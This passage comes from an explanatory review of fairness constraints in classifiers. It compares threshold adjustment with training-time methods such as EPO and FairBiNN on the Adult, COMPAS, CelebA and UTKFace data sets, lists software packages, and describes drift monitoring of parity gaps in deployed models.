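Most of the improvement came from lowering the men's rate. In the logistic model, the share of men predicted to earn over $50,000 fell by 8.4 points and the share of women rose by 1.0. In the network, the men's share fell by 6.4 points and the women's rose by 1.8. Critics call this levelling down. If a positive prediction is a benefit, such as a loan offer, women gain little from a change that makes men considerably worse off.

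The constraint also reversed the gap in equal opportunity. High-earning men had been more likely than high-earning women to get a correct prediction, and after the constraint they were less likely. Rivas and Frank prove that even exact parity is compatible with any equal-opportunity gap from −100 to +100 points. Near the point where the gap crossed zero, it varied between runs by more than its average distance from zero, so the experiment does not show which budget would equalise both measures.

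Rivas and Frank did not include a model trained with the parity budget but without adversarial examples, or one trained with a fixed penalty. Their results therefore show that a multiplier can bring a small network to a chosen level of parity, but not that it works better than a well-chosen penalty or separate thresholds.

### Trade-off curves and lucky points

Sakata and Fukuchi compared training methods against threshold adjustment on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on Adult and COMPAS. Two of the methods, EPO and FairBiNN, balance accuracy against parity during training, so a new model must be trained for each balance. FairBayes trains an ordinary model once and then applies the threshold rule above with ten different limits.

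The hypervolume summarises each method's trade-off curve. Each trained model is a point on a plot of accuracy against the parity gap, and the hypervolume is the area of the region that is worse than at least one of the method's points on both measures, out to a fixed worst corner. A larger area is better. The values are averages over five runs.

| Data set | FairBayes (thresholds) | EPO (training) | FairBiNN (training) |
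|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

Thresholds did better than both training methods on Adult and worse than both on UTKFace and COMPAS. On COMPAS, the standard deviations across runs were 0.06 to 0.08, about as large as the differences between methods. The mixed result is consistent with the theory, because thresholds are optimal only when the predicted probabilities are accurate, and accurate probabilities may be harder to learn from photographs.

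A method's bad points don't lower its hypervolume as long as it also has some good ones. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also measured an inverted hypervolume, which grows when a method produces poor results at some settings. FairBayes did better than both training methods on this measure for all four data sets. On UTKFace it scored 0.156, against 0.444 for EPO and 0.258 for FairBiNN. A developer who can train many models and discard the bad ones might choose a training method, but one who has to rely on a single run would be safer with thresholds.

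Choosing the best points on the test set also makes a method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings all have a true parity gap of 5 points, and the test set measures each with an independent error of 2 points. The smallest of the ten measured gaps will be about 1.9 points on average. In practice the errors are less independent, because all the models are tested on the same cases, but the bias remains, and it favours methods with more settings to try. To avoid it, researchers can choose settings on validation data and measure only the chosen model on the test set, as Rivas and Frank did when choosing which epoch's model to keep.

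Their own method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, combines the two approaches. It trains the network so that the people whose decisions would change under exact parity have scores close to the exact-parity threshold, then applies the FairBayes rule. Its hypervolume was higher than that of FairBayes on all four data sets and higher than that of EPO on three. On Adult it scored 0.801 and FairBayes scored 0.785, a difference well within the variation between runs. None of these comparisons included the proxy-Lagrangian method.

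### Software

| Package | Works with | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO) | TensorFlow | Google's library for rate constraints, including the method of Cotter and colleagues |
| Fairlearn | Finished classifiers | Separate thresholds for each group |
| Cooper | PyTorch | Lagrange multipliers, with optional damping |
| humancompatible.train | PyTorch | SSL-ALM, Stochastic Ghost and the switching subgradient method |

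The constraints a developer can impose depend partly on the package. TFCO accepts constraints on positive-prediction rates directly. *humancompatible.train* (2025) presents its package as work in progress and demonstrates it on a fairness problem. Its algorithms need constraints with useful gradients, so a developer who wants parity must supply a smooth surrogate and check the actual positive-prediction rates separately. Bosák and colleagues have also released their method, which adds a few lines to an ordinary PyTorch training loop.

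### Evidence from systems in use

All the comparisons in this section used stored data sets. Cotter and colleagues also used stored data when they tested the proxy-Lagrangian method on problems from Google, measuring errors on held-out examples rather than live decisions. A stored test set cannot show what happens when the applicants change or a bank retrains its model.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* simulated this stage with a monitor that adds up small excesses over time. In each period, the monitor subtracts 0.11 from the measured parity gap and adds the result to a running score, which cannot fall below zero. It raises an alert when the score passes 0.1. A model with a constant gap of 0.193 adds 0.083 per period, so the alert comes in the second period. A constant gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 per period, so the alert comes in the third.

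Nine of the 21 adjusted models had a gap above 0.1 from the start, and the monitor flagged them within two periods. Some of these would have passed as improvements in a single audit because their gaps had narrowed. For the other models, the study gradually widened the gap until 60% of the improvement was lost. The monitor flagged five of them seven or eight periods into the change. It missed one whose gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13, because the accumulated excess had not reached 0.1 when the simulation ended.

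The study leaves validation on real deployments to future work. It notes that commercial tools such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify already do similar monitoring. Clarify recomputes bias measures on successive windows of live data and sends an alert when they leave a permitted range. Measuring parity requires no labels, so a bank could detect a widening gap this way long before it learns which borrowers have repaid.
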